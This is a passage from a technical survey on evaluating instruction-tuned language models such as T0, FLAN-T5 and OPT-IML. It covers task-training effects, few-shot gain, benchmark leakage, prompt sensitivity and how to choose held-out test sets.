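| 36 instruction-tuned and chat models | MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
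| 36 instruction-tuned and chat models | GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH remained significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect this is because their fine-tuning data was too different from these tests. For example, MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But the remaining gaps could equally reflect real progress.

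The causal claim assumes saturation, meaning that the fine-tuning is long enough that earlier practice no longer matters. Older models caught up, which is some evidence for this. For GSM8K, a separate analysis estimated that newer models had an advantage of 0.0 points for reasons other than task training, but the standard error was 3.2, so the results are compatible with a real advantage of up to about 6 points. In addition, 600,000 worked maths problems teach maths as well as the answer format, and no reformatting experiment separates these two effects for GSM8K as one does for MMLU.

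### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose this kind of fine-tuning as a standard step in comparing models. The procedure is:

1. Collect a large set of examples of the task that doesn't include the test. For a multiple-choice exam, the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks will do.
2. Choose the training settings. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, had by far the largest effect, and some models got worse until they lowered it.
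3. Fine-tune every model in the comparison on the same examples for the same number of epochs (they used three), including models that have probably trained on such data before.
4. Test all the fine-tuned models in the same way and compare these scores.

This moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one model by 16. Unlike searching for leaks, the approach doesn't require a tester to know what any model trained on.

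The main drawback of fine-tuning every model on the task before testing is that the result is no longer few-shot. If a tester fine-tunes T0++ and FLAN-T5 on RTE's 2,500 training rows and then compares them on the validation split, the comparison is much fairer than one between the released models, but both scores now measure supervised learning. Fine-tuning also doesn't correct for memorised test questions, and it needs far more compute than testing. The fine-tuning took about 10,000 H100 GPU-hours, compared with about 400 for the tests.

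A model's score also depends on which data it is fine-tuned on. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on a 500-question maths test varied by over 16% across the datasets. They also point out that the data for the MMLU adjustment is largely reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge.

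The alternative needs only one labelled example. The model is first trained on that example with reinforcement learning, to learn the format. It is then trained on the test questions without their labels, and is rewarded when its answer matches its most common answer to the question. The choice of example changed the result by less than 1%. In the original papers, versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model that developers had tuned for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After this procedure, the gap almost disappeared.

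Another drawback of the method is that the model trains on the test questions. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of a test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half, but a tester who uses the method still can't describe the test items as held out.

Some models really are better than others, so an adjustment that removed every difference between them would be suspicious. After this adjustment, larger models still beat smaller ones in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, and in Wang and Heckel's experiment, models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead.

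### Is training on common tasks simply progress?

People use language models for a fairly predictable range of tasks, so training a model on those tasks makes it more useful. Some developers do this openly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps the top 10% of tokens. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a model generalises to unfamiliar tasks if its developers can train it on every common task.

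Spiesberger and colleagues accept this objection to their project as valid. They reply that evaluation normally assumes a strict separation between training and test data, so researchers who abandon that assumption should say so. They add that even a model that interpolates perfectly between its training examples may not be equivalent, in practice, to one that can handle new kinds of problem.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mostly agree with the objection but draw a different conclusion. They compare training on the test task to the altitude training some runners did before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers didn't ban and other athletes took up. They think nobody could enforce a ban on task training, so they propose giving every model the same preparation. They add that developers usually adapt a base model before deploying it, so its score without adaptation may be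 a poor guide to how it will perform.

The objection justifies the training, but not a few-shot claim about the resulting model. A score on a task that developers chose to add to the training data is weak evidence of how the model will perform on a task that nobody has added yet.

### What carries over to T0-style mixtures

The effect of answer format probably carries over best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found it in both base and instruction-tuned models, and FLAN-T5's multiple-choice training data already gave it much of the practice that the researchers gave older models. So part of its lead over an ordinary base model on MMLU is likely skill with the format. The size of that part is unknown, and 7 points would be a poor guess because FLAN-T5 has a different architecture and a far larger training mixture.

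The finding that training on a benchmark raises scores on its unseen items also carries over, at least in direction. As in ordinary supervised learning, training on 2,500 RTE rows should help with the validation rows. The MuSR experiment shows that a few hundred examples can be enough, even when 95% of the mixture is unrelated. But RTE makes up much less than 5% of FLAN-T5's mixture, and a large model trained on many inference datasets might have scored almost as well without RTE.

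The finding that such gains stay within one benchmark probably doesn't apply to RTE. BERT did better on RTE after training on MultiNLI, so skill at inference transfers between datasets. A tester therefore can't assume that a model trained on several other inference datasets has no advantage on RTE over one trained on none.

The finding least certain to carry over is that post-training can bring back old leaks. T5's pretraining text might include RTE questions with their answers, and instruction tuning on RTE's training split might lead the model to reproduce those answers. Google's check of the first FLAN found no sign that a leak affected its RTE score, but that model was not trained on RTE's training split, so the question remains open for FLAN-T5.

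None of these experiments gives a number that a tester could subtract from a published score. The measured effects on unseen items range from a loss of almost 9 points to a gain of about 22, depending on the test, the model and the form of the duplicates. Models that differ only in their exposure would give a better estimate. BigScience released a pair that comes close, T0+ and T0++, whose training data differs by six SuperGLUE tasks, including BoolQ. The difference between their BoolQ scores roughly measures how much dataset overlap adds to a score in this kind of mixture, although the other five tasks and the randomness of training also contribute to it.

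## What few-shot examples measure in an instruction-tuned model

A tester can avoid benchmark leakage by choosing a test that the model's developers held out. Even then, the few-shot score can be poor evidence that the model learned from the demonstrations, because instruction tuning changes what demonstrations do.

Few-shot gain isolates their effect:

$$G_k = A_k - A_0$$

Let $A_k$ be a model's accuracy with $k$ demonstrations in the prompt, so $A_0$ is its accuracy with none. A model that scores 80% on RTE with five demonstrations and 78% with none has a gain $A_5 - A_0$ of 2 points, so nearly all of its accuracy was there without the demonstrations. A second model might go from 55% to 70%. The first model is better at RTE, but only the second gives much evidence of learning from the five demonstrations.

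### OPT-IML's lead at zero shots

Iyer and colleagues evaluated OPT and OPT-IML on 14 tests that they had kept out of OPT-IML's training. For some tests they held out the dataset, and for others the whole category. They ran each test with no demonstrations and with 32, shortening the prompt when 32 didn't fit, and used the same single prompt per test that OPT's developers had used.

| Size | OPT, 0 → 32 | Gain | OPT-IML, 0 → 32 | Gain |
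|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 54.4 → 54.3 | −0.1 | 56.9 → 54.0 | −2.9 |
| 30B | 59.2 → 60.5 | +1.3 | 66.3 → 64.4 | −1.9 |
| 175B | 61.4 → 69.9 | +8.5 | 68.2 → 70.3 | +2.1 |

At 175 billion parameters, OPT-IML leads OPT by 6.8 points without demonstrations and by 0.4 points with 32. So on these prompts, instruction tuning and 32 demonstrations are close to substitutes for each other. One small test, CB, exaggerates the difference in how much the two models gain from demonstrations, because OPT gained 23.6 points on it and OPT-IML lost 16. Without CB, the average gains are 7.3 points for OPT and 3.5 for OPT-IML. OPT-IML gained less than OPT on 11 of the 14 tests.

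The gain from demonstrations also shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. Iyer and colleagues tuned the 30-billion-parameter model on between 16 and 1,531 tasks and tested it with no demonstrations and with five. Across the ten categories with both scores, the average gain fell from 17.3 points to 7.1. Both scores rose, but the zero-shot score rose about twice as much. In the held-out cause-and-effect category, which includes COPA, the gain fell from 33.2 points to −2.5.

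This makes sense if demonstrations mainly show a base model which task to do and how to phrase the answer, since instruction tuning supplies both in advance. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) tested a version of this idea by comparing base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, given correct examples in the prompt, with copies tuned on 37 FLAN tasks and tested without examples. The two sets of scores correlated significantly across tasks, though partly because some tasks are easier for every model. The tuned models solved none of the study's BIG-bench tasks that the base models failed with examples. The tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was furthest above chance on tasks it had trained on, less so on related tasks and least on unfamiliar ones. Tuning is therefore probably a weaker substitute for demonstrations the further a test is from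 the training data.

### The same two models with different prompts

Few-shot gain depends heavily on the prompt, because a badly worded prompt lowers $A_0$ and leaves more room for the demonstrations to help. Iyer and colleagues report RTE results for three sets of prompts, with RTE as a held-out category for OPT-IML in all three.

| Prompts | Demonstrations | OPT 175B | Gain | OPT-IML 175B | Gain |
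|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT's single prompt | 32 | 60.3 → 71.0 | +10.7 | 84.8 → 83.8 | −1.0 |
| Average over FLAN templates | 5 | 53.8 → 63.1 | +9.3 | 80.9 → 82.1 | +1.2 |
| Average over the T0 prompt pool | 5 | 54.0 → 51.6 | −2.4 | 73.4 → 82.7 | +9.3 |

In the first two rows, instruction tuning appears to remove the benefit of demonstrations, while in the third it appears to create one. OPT-IML's few-shot accuracy hardly changes across the rows (82.1 to 83.8), but its zero-shot accuracy ranges from 73.4 to 84.8. Most likely, demonstrations restored OPT-IML's usual accuracy when a prompt's wording worked poorly. The first row uses OPT's prompts, which had already been refined for GPT-3, so demonstrations had little accuracy to recover.

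Instruction-tuned models are sensitive to wording. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students write new instructions for two benchmarks and compared them with instructions from the models' training data. With the new instructions, T0++ fell from 66.1% to 54.7% on two-way classification but hardly changed on other kinds of task. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 lost 2.2 points overall. On seven BIG-bench datasets, it did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct instruction it hadn't seen. These tests used no demonstrations. Sun and colleagues cite other work in which an instruction-tuned T5 was much less sensitive to changes in wording once the prompt included examples.

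Instruction tuning doesn't always shrink the gain from few-shot examples. In the results Iyer and colleagues list, the first FLAN gained 3.9 points and its base model 3.7 on the 14 FLAN tests with both zero-shot and few-shot scores. The number of demonstrations varied by test, so these gains aren't directly comparable with OPT-IML's.

### T0's fall with five demonstrations

Demonstrations can hurt T0's performance. Iyer and colleagues gave five demonstrations per question to a version of T0 that BigScience had trained only on templates that keep each dataset's original task. The scores below are averages over several prompts.

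| Test | T0 11B, 0 → 5 | OPT-IML 175B, 0 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 80.2 → 47.3 | 73.4 → 82.7 |
| CB | 58.5 → 48.9 | 56.4 → 75.6 |
| ANLI, first round | 42.1 → 33.6 | 42.2 → 44.3 |
| StoryCloze | 96.7 → 94.1 | 95.0 → 93.3 |
| Winograd task | 58.6 → 63.5 | 59.2 → 53.8 |
| Average of 12 tests | 53.8 → 47.8 | 53.2 → 55.6 |

With few-shot examples, T0's score on RTE fell by 33 points, to below the majority baseline. On all three rounds of ANLI, which has three labels, it fell to almost exactly chance. The average understates the drop because it includes two tests of social bias on which every model has identical zero-shot and few-shot scores, presumably because those tests had no few-shot version. On the other ten tests, T0 lost about 7 points on average.

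T0 had the same weights in both conditions, so it could still do textual inference, but not with five examples in front of the question. The 47.3% therefore measures its response to an unfamiliar kind of prompt, not its ability to learn RTE from five examples.

Iyer and colleagues offer two explanations for why T0 handles few-shot prompts less well than OPT-IML. The first is that T0's training prompts contained no demonstrations. The second is that T0 has T5's encoder-decoder design, while OPT is a decoder-only model that processes prompt and answer as one continuous text. They note that OPT-IML was not trained on demonstrations either, and argue that decoder-only models generalise better to few-shot prompts even without that training.

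### The same architecture with and without few-shot templates

An experiment in *The Flan Collection* separates the two explanations. The researchers tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5, an encoder-decoder like T0, on several versions of the training mixture, including one without the templates that contain demonstrations. "Held-In" refers to eight tasks in FLAN-T5's training mixture, including RTE.

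| Training mixture | Held-In, zero-shot / few-shot | Gain | MMLU, zero-shot / few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | +1.0 | 50.3 / 52.4 | +2.1 |
| Without few-shot templates | 72.5 / 62.2 | −10.3 | 47.3 / 38.7 | −8.6 |
| T0's prompt pool | 70.5 / 62.8 | −7.7 | 46.1 / 34.1 | −12.0 |

The architecture may make a model more vulnerable, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the same encoder-decoder gains slightly from few-shot examples when trained on few-shot templates and loses heavily when trained without them. OPT-IML-Max also had no training on demonstrations, and few-shot examples lowered its MMLU score by 5.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 3.1 at 30 billion and 2.0 at 175 billion. T0++, with 11 billion parameters, fell by 13.0 points (from 46.7 to 33.7). Even the smallest OPT-IML-Max lost less than half as much, so size alone doesn't explain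 the difference either.

In the Held-In columns, the model trained without few-shot templates lost 10 points from few-shot examples on tasks whose training rows it had seen. When training included the templates, the gain on those tasks was about as small as on MMLU, which was held out. A few-shot gain near or below zero therefore can't be used to detect leakage, because it is compatible with any level of exposure.

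FLAN-T5 can still benefit from demonstrations when a task is unfamiliar. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same 3-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 without demonstrations and 39.3 with them, a gain of 13.1 points. The version trained without few-shot templates gained only 3.2 points. Some of the larger gain probably comes from learning the required answer format, because the 23 tasks differ so much.

Training on a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts also improved accuracy on both. Zero-shot accuracy improved markedly when as little as 5% of the training prompts included demonstrations, and few-shot accuracy improved when 10% of zero-shot prompts were added to a few-shot mixture. Scores peaked somewhere between 10% and 90% few-shot prompts, so the exact share mattered little.

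### Why OPT-IML's developers dropped training on demonstrations

Iyer and colleagues tried the same idea for OPT-IML and abandoned it. They wanted a model that would work with any number of demonstrations, because models trained with a fixed number tend to do best with that number. Tk-Instruct, for example, was trained with two. On three held-out categories of Super-NaturalInstructions, its ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference answer, was 46.1 without demonstrations, 65.3 with two and 58.4 with five. Base OPT 175B scored 33.3, 7.7 and 45.2, an even stranger pattern that probably reflects the prompt format more than any learning.

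Their method, which builds on earlier work known as MetaICL, was:

1. For each training example, draw a number of demonstrations $k$ between 0 and 5 at random, with small numbers much more likely.
2. Take $k$ other examples of the same task and put them in the prompt, separated by three line breaks.
3. Train the model to produce the answer to the last example only. In a variant called suffix loss, train it to produce the first demonstration's answer and everything after it.

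The proportions they report match the formula

$$P(k) = \frac{(k+1)^{-a}}{\sum_{j=0}^{5} (j+1)^{-a}}$$

With $a = 4$, 92.5% of training examples had no demonstrations, and with $a = 2$, 67.1% had none. The heavy weight on zero was deliberate, because demonstrations make prompts longer, which leaves fewer different examples and fewer answer tokens to learn from in each batch and makes training unstable. But the experiment tested the models with exactly five demonstrations, and by the same formula, fewer than 2% of training examples had five even with $a = 2$.

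The average five-shot score fell from 56.0 to between 51.6 and 55.0, depending on the version. The damage was concentrated in tasks where the model has to write its answer. It often stopped following the pattern in the demonstrations, for instance by giving short answers after examples that showed step-by-step reasoning. Iyer and colleagues then changed the separator at test time from three line breaks to two, and most of the damage disappeared. These are the five-shot scores for the version with $a = 4$ and no suffix loss:

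| Category | No demonstrations in training | With demonstrations, three line breaks | With demonstrations, two line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogy | 55.9 | 36.5 | 55.8 |
| Stereotype detection | 79.9 | 67.6 | 81.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.3 | 3.3 | 9.7 |

So the model had overfitted to the separator. Three line breaks had presumably become a cue for the kind of short answer that followed them in training.

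With two line breaks as the separator, all four versions trained on demonstrations beat the baseline on average. Most of that advantage came from summarisation, and on the other ten categories it was only 0.4 to 1.6 points. Training on demonstrations also added 2 to 3% on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Iyer and colleagues nevertheless left it out of the released models because the answers were so poor with the original separator. They suggest that random separators might solve the problem. FLAN-T5's training prompts varied both the separators and the position of the instruction, which may be one reason training on demonstrations worked better there.

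### Label copying and demonstrations that don't fit

Training on demonstrations also has a drawback, because a model can learn to reuse answers from the prompt. Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, put the same eight demonstrations, all from tasks other than the one being tested, before every question. This helped base models and several instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, but it lowered the scores of FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML 30B.

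FLAN-T5 often answered with a label copied from one of the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues suggest that it treated the unrelated examples as examples of the task being tested, as it was trained to do. For OPT-IML, they note that the model generally does worse with examples than without them at that size. These observations are preliminary, with no published scores, and they don't show that FLAN-T5 copies labels when the demonstrations come from the right task.

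Copying would be much harder to notice in an ordinary few-shot RTE prompt, because a copied label is always "yes" or "no" and so looks like a real answer. If four of the five demonstrations are labeled "yes", a copying model will tend to answer "yes", and its accuracy will be close to the share of test questions whose correct answer is "yes".

Long prompts can also reduce the number of demonstrations a model sees. Ye and colleagues limited the input to 1,024 tokens for every model outside the GPT-3 family, including FLAN-T5, and dropped any demonstrations that didn't fit. If each example takes 300 tokens, as one with a long passage easily can, only two demonstrations fit alongside the question. A result reported as five-shot is then a two-shot result, and it may be hard to compare with the score of a model that accepts longer inputs.

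### Gains in newer models

Recent work on newer models has found effects in both directions, and little of it reports the gain itself. The broadest comparison is by İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, who tested 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 21 standard tasks with demonstrations. The tuned model won in 9 pairs and the base model in the other 9. The researchers then blended each pair:

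$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B)$$

$W_B$ and $W_I$ are the weights of the base and tuned models, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (base) to 1 (tuned) in steps of one eighth. The fully tuned model never had the best few-shot score. For Llama 2 70B, the base model scored 64.8, the tuned model 60.9, and a blend with $\lambda = 2/8$ scored 65.9. The blends chosen for their few-shot scores were worse at open-ended instructions.

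İrsoy and colleagues chose the best of nine blends using the same tasks on which they report its score, which slightly inflates that score. But the improvement exceeded half a point for 15 of the 18 models, and the fully tuned model never came first, so some effects of tuning on these models interfere with few-shot prompting. The study has no zero-shot scores, so it can't show whether the demonstrations helped the tuned models less or those models were worse at the tasks.

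In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report GSM8K scores for the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, with no demonstrations and with eight. The tuned model gained more from the demonstrations, the reverse of OPT-IML's pattern. It went from about 58% to 91.5%, a gain of about 33 points, while the base model went from 90.8% to 95.4%, a gain of less than 5.

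Part of this is a ceiling effect, since a base model at 90.8% has little left to gain. The researchers also gave each model 20 attempts per question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, but they generated the attempts differently for base and tuned models, which makes the zero-shot gap between them hard to interpret. That difference doesn't explain why the tuned model did so much better with eight examples than with none. Without examples, it solved only 58% of school maths problems in 20 attempts each, probably because of the form of the prompt or of the answer, which the examples then corrected.

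Two narrower studies also disagree. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), 12 of 20 instruction-tuned models gave more acceptable answers to simple instructions with three examples than with none, but the gains were small and didn't increase steadily with model size. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), the tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all detected illicit promotion better than their base versions when each model had 32 demonstrations. The study doesn't report zero-shot scores, so most of that lead could have been present without any demonstrations, as it was for OPT-IML.

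### Telling the explanations apart

A small or negative gain has several possible causes, and each of them predicts a different result when the tester changes one thing.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model can already do the task | Give the same prompts to its base model | The base model gains and the tuned model doesn't |
| Few-shot prompts are unfamiliar | Use few-shot prompts on a dataset from the model's own training mixture | Accuracy falls there too |
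| Overfitting to separators | Change only the separator between demonstrations | Accuracy recovers |
| Label copying | Change the order and balance of the demonstrations' labels | Predictions follow the labels |
| Demonstrations cut off | Count how many reach the model | Fewer than the paper reports |

T0's result on RTE fits the second row. Nobody has published the exact check for T0, but the ablation showed that T5 models trained without few-shot templates score lower on their own training tasks when given few-shot examples. OPT-IML 175B's result on RTE fits the first row with two of the three sets of prompts. The third set doesn't fit, which is a reason to run every comparison with several prompts.

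The tester who compares five-shot RTE scores for T0++, FLAN-T5 and the two versions of OPT-IML would probably see T0++ score far below FLAN-T5, because T0++ was not trained on demonstrations. The tester might attribute the whole gap to FLAN-T5's exposure to RTE. Adding zero-shot scores would show how much of the gap appears only when the prompt includes demonstrations.

None of these checks measures how well a tuned model can learn from demonstrations when it has to. One way to measure this is to replace RTE's "yes" and "no" with two arbitrary words, such as "blue" and "green", without explaining them. $A_0$ is then about 50% for any model, because only the demonstrations show which word means what. A model with no gain on ordinary RTE and a large gain on this version can learn from examples but didn't need them for the ordinary task. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model trained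 heavily on "yes" and "no" may struggle to answer with other words even after working out the rule.

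## Choosing a model and a test set that support a held-out claim

Even when a tester knows what a model trained on and how it responds to demonstrations, the choice of model and test set depends on the claim the tester wants to make. It helps to write that claim down before looking at any models, because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another.

### Starting from the claim

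| Claim | What the model must not have trained on | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| It can learn a new task from k examples | Any dataset from the task category, or from a close relative of it | Accuracy with k demonstrations and with none |
| It can handle a new dataset of a familiar kind | The test's own dataset, or another dataset built from the same source | Accuracy, with the related training datasets named |
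| It does the task well enough to use | The test questions themselves | Accuracy, next to ordinary supervised models |

FLAN-T5's RTE score can support only the claim about usefulness, because the model trained on RTE's training split.

With the claim written down, the rest of the decision goes in this order:

1. Look up every pair of model release and test in the developers' lists, and search the training text if it is public.
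2. Keep the pairs that meet the condition for the claim.
3. If too few pairs remain, change the test first, because that is usually cheaper than changing the model.
4. If no suitable test exists, change the model. Retrain one only if the claim is about instruction tuning itself.
5. Run each remaining pair with k demonstrations and with none, and run the base model on the same prompts.
6. Label the other pairs by what they can support, or drop them.

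### The options and their costs

| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A base model | Only the test runs | Its pretraining text may contain the test, and it may answer in the wrong format |
| A tuned model, on a category it never trained on | A lookup | Few categories qualify, and the model may handle demonstrations badly |
| Retraining with the category withheld | Days of large-scale computing per category | The score describes a model that nobody else uses |
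| A test written after the model's data cutoff | Writing and labelling several hundred questions | It may differ from older tests in difficulty and format |
| The same model, with the result labelled as supervised | Nothing | It gives up the few-shot claim |

Not every base model is a usable substitute. T0's base model has 11 billion parameters but averaged only 49.6% with demonstrations on nine of T0's held-out datasets, while a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 57.2%. OPT is a better choice for an experiment that includes OPT-IML, because the two differ only in instruction tuning.

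A new test is the cleanest option for T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML, since none of them can have trained on questions written in 2023 or later, but labelling it is an obstacle. The paper introducing RAFT, a benchmark of practical classification tasks, reports that people are willing to label about 50 examples for a task with a few thousand unlabelled ones. If a model scores 70% on 50 questions, the standard error is about 6.5 points, which is too large to separate most models. With 500 questions it is about 2 points.

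### Retraining with a category withheld

To test the first FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 categories and, for each category they wanted to test, tuned a new model on all the others. This leave-one-category-out evaluation gives the strongest evidence that a tuned model can do an unfamiliar kind of task, because the tester controls what the model was trained on.

Deciding which task categories overlap still takes judgement. Wei and colleagues dropped paraphrase data from training when they tested inference. When they tested their category for reading comprehension that requires common sense, they dropped both ordinary reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

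Wei and colleagues evaluated ten task types, and tuning each model took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. One run for each task type would occupy that hardware for 25 days, but a tester who needs only natural language inference needs one run. For comparison, one training run of T0 took 27 hours on 512 cores.

Retraining a much smaller model would take less compute but might give the wrong answer. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved performance on held-out categories for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. The threshold probably depends on the architecture and the training data, since T0, with only 11 billion parameters, improved on its base model. A negative result from a small retrained model is therefore weak evidence of how a large one would perform.

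#### The same-source rule

Withholding a category doesn't remove source overlap. For example, writing hypotheses for RTE's premises is in a different category from RTE, so withholding RTE's category would leave that task in the training data.

For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues therefore excluded any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. They needed this rule because contributors often made several tasks from one dataset, including tasks based on intermediate steps in its creation, such as rating the quality of the questions. The rule left 757 training tasks for the English tests, out of about 920 English tasks outside the test set, so it seems to have removed about 160.

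A tester has to apply the same-source rule to everything the model trained on, not just the last stage. In *Auto-Instruct*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to choose the best instruction for a prompt, using 575 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks for training and 91 for testing. They followed the rule, but they started from FLAN-T5-Large, whose training mixture contains most of Super-NaturalInstructions, probably including nearly all of the 91 test tasks.

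This may not have affected the result much, because a different model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote the answers. The method scored 2.7 points higher than choosing an instruction at random on the Super-NaturalInstructions tests and 1.2 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, which FLAN-T5's developers held out. We would expect a smaller gain on BIG-Bench Hard if exposure had helped, but those tasks may also be less like the 575 training tasks, and the two tests use different metrics.

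### The case for tuned models: T-Few

Liu, Tam and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, give the best argument for using a tuned model in few-shot research. Their method, T-Few, starts from T0 and trains on the few labelled examples instead of putting them in the prompt:

1. Add small vectors to T0 that rescale some of its internal activations, so that an activation $x$ becomes $l \odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two element by element. Every entry of $l$ starts at 1, so the model is unchanged at first.
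2. Train only these vectors on T0's own training mixture for 100,000 steps.
3. For each new task, train the vectors on 20 to 70 labelled examples for 1,000 steps of eight examples each. With the median of 41 examples, the model sees each one about 195 times.
4. Score the test by rank classification.

The training objective is the usual one plus a term that lowers the probability of wrong answers and a term that corrects for the length of the answer options. Liu and colleagues used identical settings for every dataset.

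They tested T-Few on the nine datasets that T0's developers had held out by category, including RTE, CB, ANLI and COPA:

| Method | Parameters | Labelled examples of the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11 billion | 20 to 70, for training | 72.4 |
| T0 | 11 billion | None | 66.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20 to 70, in the prompt | 66.6 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 20 to 70, in the prompt | 60.3 |

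T-Few also took far less computation to run. Training it took about as much as GPT-3 uses to answer 20 questions with a full prompt of examples.

#### Is the comparison with GPT-3 fair?

The test sets are a good choice because T0 had not trained on any dataset from their categories. T0 had trained on 39 other labelled datasets and GPT-3 on none, but this difference is acceptable if the claim is that T-Few needs few labelled examples *of the new task*.

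The result is less clear evidence that fine-tuning is a better way to learn from examples than prompting. The comparison changes the model as well as the method, and T0 without any examples already matched GPT-3 with dozens. T-Few's few-shot gain is its 5.5-point improvement over T0 without examples. Liu and colleagues also found that T0 did worse with demonstrations in the prompt than without them, but T0 was not trained on such prompts. A fairer test of the two methods would fine-tune and prompt the same model, one that can use demonstrations.

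Liu and colleagues also used labels from the same nine datasets to design T-Few, judging each design choice by the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T0. The extra loss terms raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.3%, and training the vectors on T0's mixture first raised it from 64.6% to 65.8%. They also chose T0 itself after comparing several models. By the standard of true few-shot learning, T-Few is therefore a tuned method, even when applied to the larger T0. This tuning probably gave T-Few less of an advantage over GPT-3 than it seems, because OpenAI also compared prompts on validation data. Liu and colleagues reported the median over many prompt templates, a stricter standard than GPT-3's single chosen prompt.

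#### RAFT as a check

RAFT avoids most of these problems, because Liu and colleagues applied their finished recipe to it without changes. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues collected 11 classification tasks with practical uses, such as finding unfair clauses in terms of service or identifying reports of drug side effects. Each task has 50 labelled examples and no validation set. The rules allow training on other datasets, so a method built on T0 is eligible.

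T-Few's F1 score, averaged over classes and tasks, was 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for crowdworkers, who mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and 62.7% for GPT-3. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. These results are the best evidence that T-Few works on new tasks.

RAFT is also a good few-shot test because a base model made a large gain with examples, which leaves plenty of room to measure learning from them. GPT-3 scored 29.2% without examples, below the 33.1% for always choosing the most common class, and gained 33.5 points with examples.

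According to Alex and colleagues, the test labels are private for only two of RAFT's 11 datasets. The labels for the other nine are public but hard to find, and the rules discourage looking for them. Liu and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that RAFT's test labels aren't public and that this makes cheating impossible. A model could have trained on RAFT's source datasets, so a tester needs to check this for each model.

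T0 is unlikely to have trained on RAFT's source datasets, because its developers excluded datasets that require specialist knowledge or come from social media. OPT-IML-Max probably did train on one of RAFT's sources, TweetEval, which supplies the hate-speech task. Its training pool draws on CrossFit, and Alex and colleagues note that CrossFit includes TweetEval.

### Aren't base models contaminated too?

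Someone who wants to keep FLAN-T5 in a few-shot comparison can argue that pretraining exposes base models to benchmark data by accident, just as instruction tuning does openly. GPT-3's developers estimated that 57% of the test examples in LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, were in GPT-3's training text. LAMBADA's passages come from a collection of books that GPT-3 trained on. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* adds that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to labelled training data.

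But exposure to a test set's text matters more when the text includes the answers, as LAMBADA's passages do, than when it comes without labels, like an RTE premise on a news site.

Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, measured how much unlabelled test text helps. For each of 25 classification tasks, one copy of a model continued pretraining on the test texts without their labels, and another copy on different texts from the same dataset. Both then trained on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples. With BERT and GPT-2, continued pretraining on the different texts raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points on average. Using the test texts instead changed the result by less than half a point in either direction. Mistral 7B, which Dubey tested without labelled examples, also showed no advantage from the test texts.

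These are small models by current standards, and Dubey warns that Mistral may already have been trained on the datasets, which could hide an effect. The experiment also doesn't cover text that includes the labels. Still, it is good evidence that the most common kind of accidental exposure does much less damage than 2,500 labelled training rows.

Replacing a base model with its instruction-tuned version doesn't remove its exposure to benchmark data. FLAN-T5 has been exposed to any benchmark data in T5's web pretraining text, plus the labelled datasets used for instruction tuning. Possible contamination of the base model is therefore a reason to choose a better test set, not to switch to FLAN-T5.

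The concern about leakage through pretraining is much stronger for recent base models, because developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, and some current base models can reproduce whole benchmark questions with their reference answers. T0's developers held out RTE and report checking that their held-out tasks hadn't leaked through the pretraining text, so a recent base model isn't automatically a safer choice than T0 for testing on RTE.

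### How published papers have handled exposure

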